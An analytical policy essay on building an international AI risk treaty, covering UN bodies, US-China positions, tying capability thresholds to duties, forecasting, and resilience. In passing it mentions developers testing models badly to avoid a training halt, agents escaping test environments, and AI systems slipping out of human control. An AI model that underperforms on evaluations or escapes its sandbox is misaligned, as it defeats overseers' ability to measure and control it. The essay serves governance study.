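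The Protocol seems the better model for duties, and the IPCC for the assessments those duties depend on. A treaty could require developers to test their models and share the results, with the tests and thresholds in an annex that the parties revise after each annual assessment. Crossing a threshold could automatically trigger less burdensome duties, such as extra testing. Halting training because of a wrong measurement would do much more harm, so for that step the treaty could instead oblige governments to meet and decide within weeks.

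### The bodies that exist today

None of the international bodies that assess AI can impose a duty or demand evidence from a company.

| Body | What it may do | What it may not do | Does it issue forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Recommend policies | It discusses possible paths to 2030 without giving its own probabilities |
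| OECD work on AI trajectories | Publish scenarios and advise governments | Bind governments through its papers | It publishes scenarios without probabilities |
| UN Scientific Panel | Publish an annual report and shorter briefs, and address the General Assembly up to twice a year | Prescribe policy or cover military AI | It describes stages of progress without dates or probabilities |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss cooperation and publish a summary by its co-chairs | Negotiate a treaty or cover military AI | No |

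The International AI Safety Report is written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN Panel. Its second full edition, published in February 2026, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as lost jobs or concentrated power. These categories help governments decide who should act, because police can pursue fraudsters but can do little about a model that fails unpredictably.

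The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* offers scenarios that range from a plateau to faster progress, and Xavier notes that the OECD considers the evidence too weak to rule out any of them. Officials can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in every case. But applying the decision rule requires a value for p, which the scenarios don't provide, so a finance minister who reads them still doesn't know how much to spend.

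The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution from August of that year, sets the rules for the UN bodies. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", almost the same formula that the IPCC uses. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the text line by line. This makes the report faster to produce and less open to political editing, but also easier for governments to ignore.

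The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its review of existing rules found more than 40 types of governance instrument, whose real-world effects were rarely measured, and concluded that nobody had turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. The report's forecasts are vague. It expects self-improving agents in the "long-term", with no date. It also says that if the current trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, a forecast that nobody can score without a date. METR had already estimated one model's time horizon at about two working days in May, at the edge of what its tests could measure, so part of this forecast may have come true before the report appeared.

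*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the Panel for defining AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build and train them. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives". The omission would matter a great deal if a treaty copied the Panel's wording, because a treaty has to assign duties to someone. It matters less in a scientific report, and as Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

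The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Two days a year leave little time for detail, and the participants have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the consultations, governments put building their own AI capacity first, while nearly all other groups put safety first.

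The resolution does contain one path towards agreement. After preparations for the New York meeting begin, its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes using the two meetings to prepare a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate. One annex would set out a common framework for testing frontier models, including shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. This would come close to tying assessments to duties, a link that is now missing. However, the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, and the General Assembly may decide at the digital policy review whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue.

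### A framework within a year?

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He called for credible, independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

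Guterres's reported proposal for common tests and baselines is more specific than most UN language about AI, because the existing principles include neither. But it sets no threshold and doesn't specify who would do the testing. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it.

Diplomats have met such a deadline before, when they negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. But they already had a framework convention from 1985, and the US government was pressing for deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. There is no UN convention on AI to build on, and the US government opposes the idea.

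### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Days later he justified this by saying that America was ahead of China and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" at the UN a year earlier (Axios, 2025). At home, the administration relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

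China says it supports global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes how Beijing sided with developing countries that want a say in AI governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that it does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. Participants in a Brookings discussion saw few clear commitments in it. Nobody has yet asked China to admit inspectors to a data centre, so its support has required few concessions, and it is hard to tell how much oversight it would accept.

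Other countries cannot simply go ahead without the United States and China. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%, according to the UN Panel. An agreement that included China but not the United States would cover at most a quarter of that computing power. The Montreal Protocol offers a way to protect countries that join early. It could enter into force only once states responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled had ratified it. An AI treaty could require ratification by states with more than 85% of the computing power, a threshold that could be met only if both the United States and China joined. Each would know that the treaty could not take effect unless its rival accepted the same limits, but either could block the treaty by refusing to ratify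 it.

This condition answers part of Trump's argument. For the United States, much of the cost of acting alone is the risk of losing its lead to China. If China accepted the same duty at the same time, C would fall, and a lower probability of harm would justify acting. That reduction depends on being able to verify that China complies, which is itself difficult.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI in the same week that Trump rejected regulation in New York. Participants at Brookings thought that progress at the UN depended on such narrow cooperation, for instance on how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. This seems a more realistic next step than a general treaty. An agreement to notify each other when an AI agent escapes its test environment would be a small commitment, so even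 people who think a disaster is unlikely could support it.

### Evidence that companies control

A trigger can work only if the measurement behind it is reliable. The UN Panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and companies design most of the safety tests. The IPCC has never faced this problem to the same degree, because oil companies do not control the world's temperature measurements.

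The ozone treaty shows why independent measurements matter. Countries report their own production and consumption, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising even though reported production was close to zero, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No similar outside measurement would reveal that an AI company had under-reported a model's abilities, although an employee or a later customer might.

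A developer also has a reason to test its model badly if a high score would stop its next training run. Any treaty that uses triggers therefore needs testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, and who have access to models before release.

### False precision

The 5% dividing line is uncertain because L and C are usually rougher guesses than p. If L could be anywhere from 10 to 40, the line could be anywhere from 10% down to 2.5%. Averaging the two forecasts of 3% and 30% gives 16.5%, which neither forecaster believes. It also hides their disagreement, which could be the most useful thing for a minister to know. Officials should at least see the range and the reasons behind it.

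Requiring agreement between several sources reduces the damage from any one mistake. Suppose three independent teams each detect a real danger 80% of the time, and each raise a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no danger. If action requires at least two teams to report a danger, a real danger will trigger it about 90% of the time, and false alarms will trigger it about 10% of the time when there is no danger. But if all three teams rely on documents that the same company selected, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of this improvement over a single team will disappear.

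Using such numbers makes officials' judgements more open, though critics could fairly ask whether they belong in diplomacy. Officials still make the same judgement without them. A government that declines to act has in effect decided that p × L is smaller than C, and if it writes down its estimates, others can challenge them.

### Forecasts that speed up the race

Publishing a forecast can change the events it describes. In the late 1950s, mistaken American estimates that the Soviet Union would soon lead in missiles helped justify a rapid US build-up. A forecast that one country will have superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could persuade its rivals to spend more on AI and test it less. Salvaggio argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power are also free advertising for the companies that sell it.

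Keeping forecasts secret would probably not help much. Leading developers make their own forecasts and share them with investors, so suppressing public ones would mainly leave smaller governments less informed. It would be more useful to publish conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a serious incident with and without compulsory testing. These direct attention to what governments can change. They also address a problem with scoring unconditional forecasts, which look wrong if governments act on a warning and the harm never occurs, even though the warning may have prevented it.

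### Should governments prepare instead?

Some researchers doubt that capability forecasts should guide policy to this extent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and putting more effort into societal resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm), which they call the most neglected defence.

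Some evidence supports their view. The UN Panel cites studies in which employment among young American workers in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Because the same technology had reached both countries, institutions may explain part of the difference, and a forecast of model capabilities alone would not have predicted it.

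Resilience measures are also easier to justify under the decision rule, because they have benefits even if the feared danger never appears. Offline backups, for example, also protect a hospital against ordinary criminals. Suppose a resilience programme costs 1, averts a loss of only 10 if AI causes serious harm, and brings benefits worth 0.8 in any case. It is worthwhile if p × 10 exceeds the remaining cost of 0.2, so at any probability above 2%. The forecaster who put the probability at 3% and opposed the earlier measure would support this one. Governments can also start such programmes without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

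The argument that institutions slow AI adoption applies less to attackers. A criminal group does not need to retrain its staff or satisfy an auditor before using a new model, and in the UK's tests of the freely downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successful simulated attack cost about $42. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. At Anthropic, the share of research and development led by AI rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months. If the most serious dangers come from these two groups, slow adoption by hospitals and ministries gives less protection than the average pace of adoption across the economy suggests.

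Resilience also cannot repair every kind of harm. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but they would not help much against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people could no longer control. Some countries are also less able to prepare than others. The UN Panel considers developing countries more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means to limit the damage, so relying on national resilience without outside funding would leave them most exposed.

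Replacing old software across a country's hospitals or expanding vaccine production takes years. A government cannot strengthen everything at once, so it needs to estimate which AI abilities will arrive first. If AI agents are likely to break into computer systems within a year and to help with biological weapons within three, the government should fund the hospital software before vaccine production, but it may have to start work on both now.
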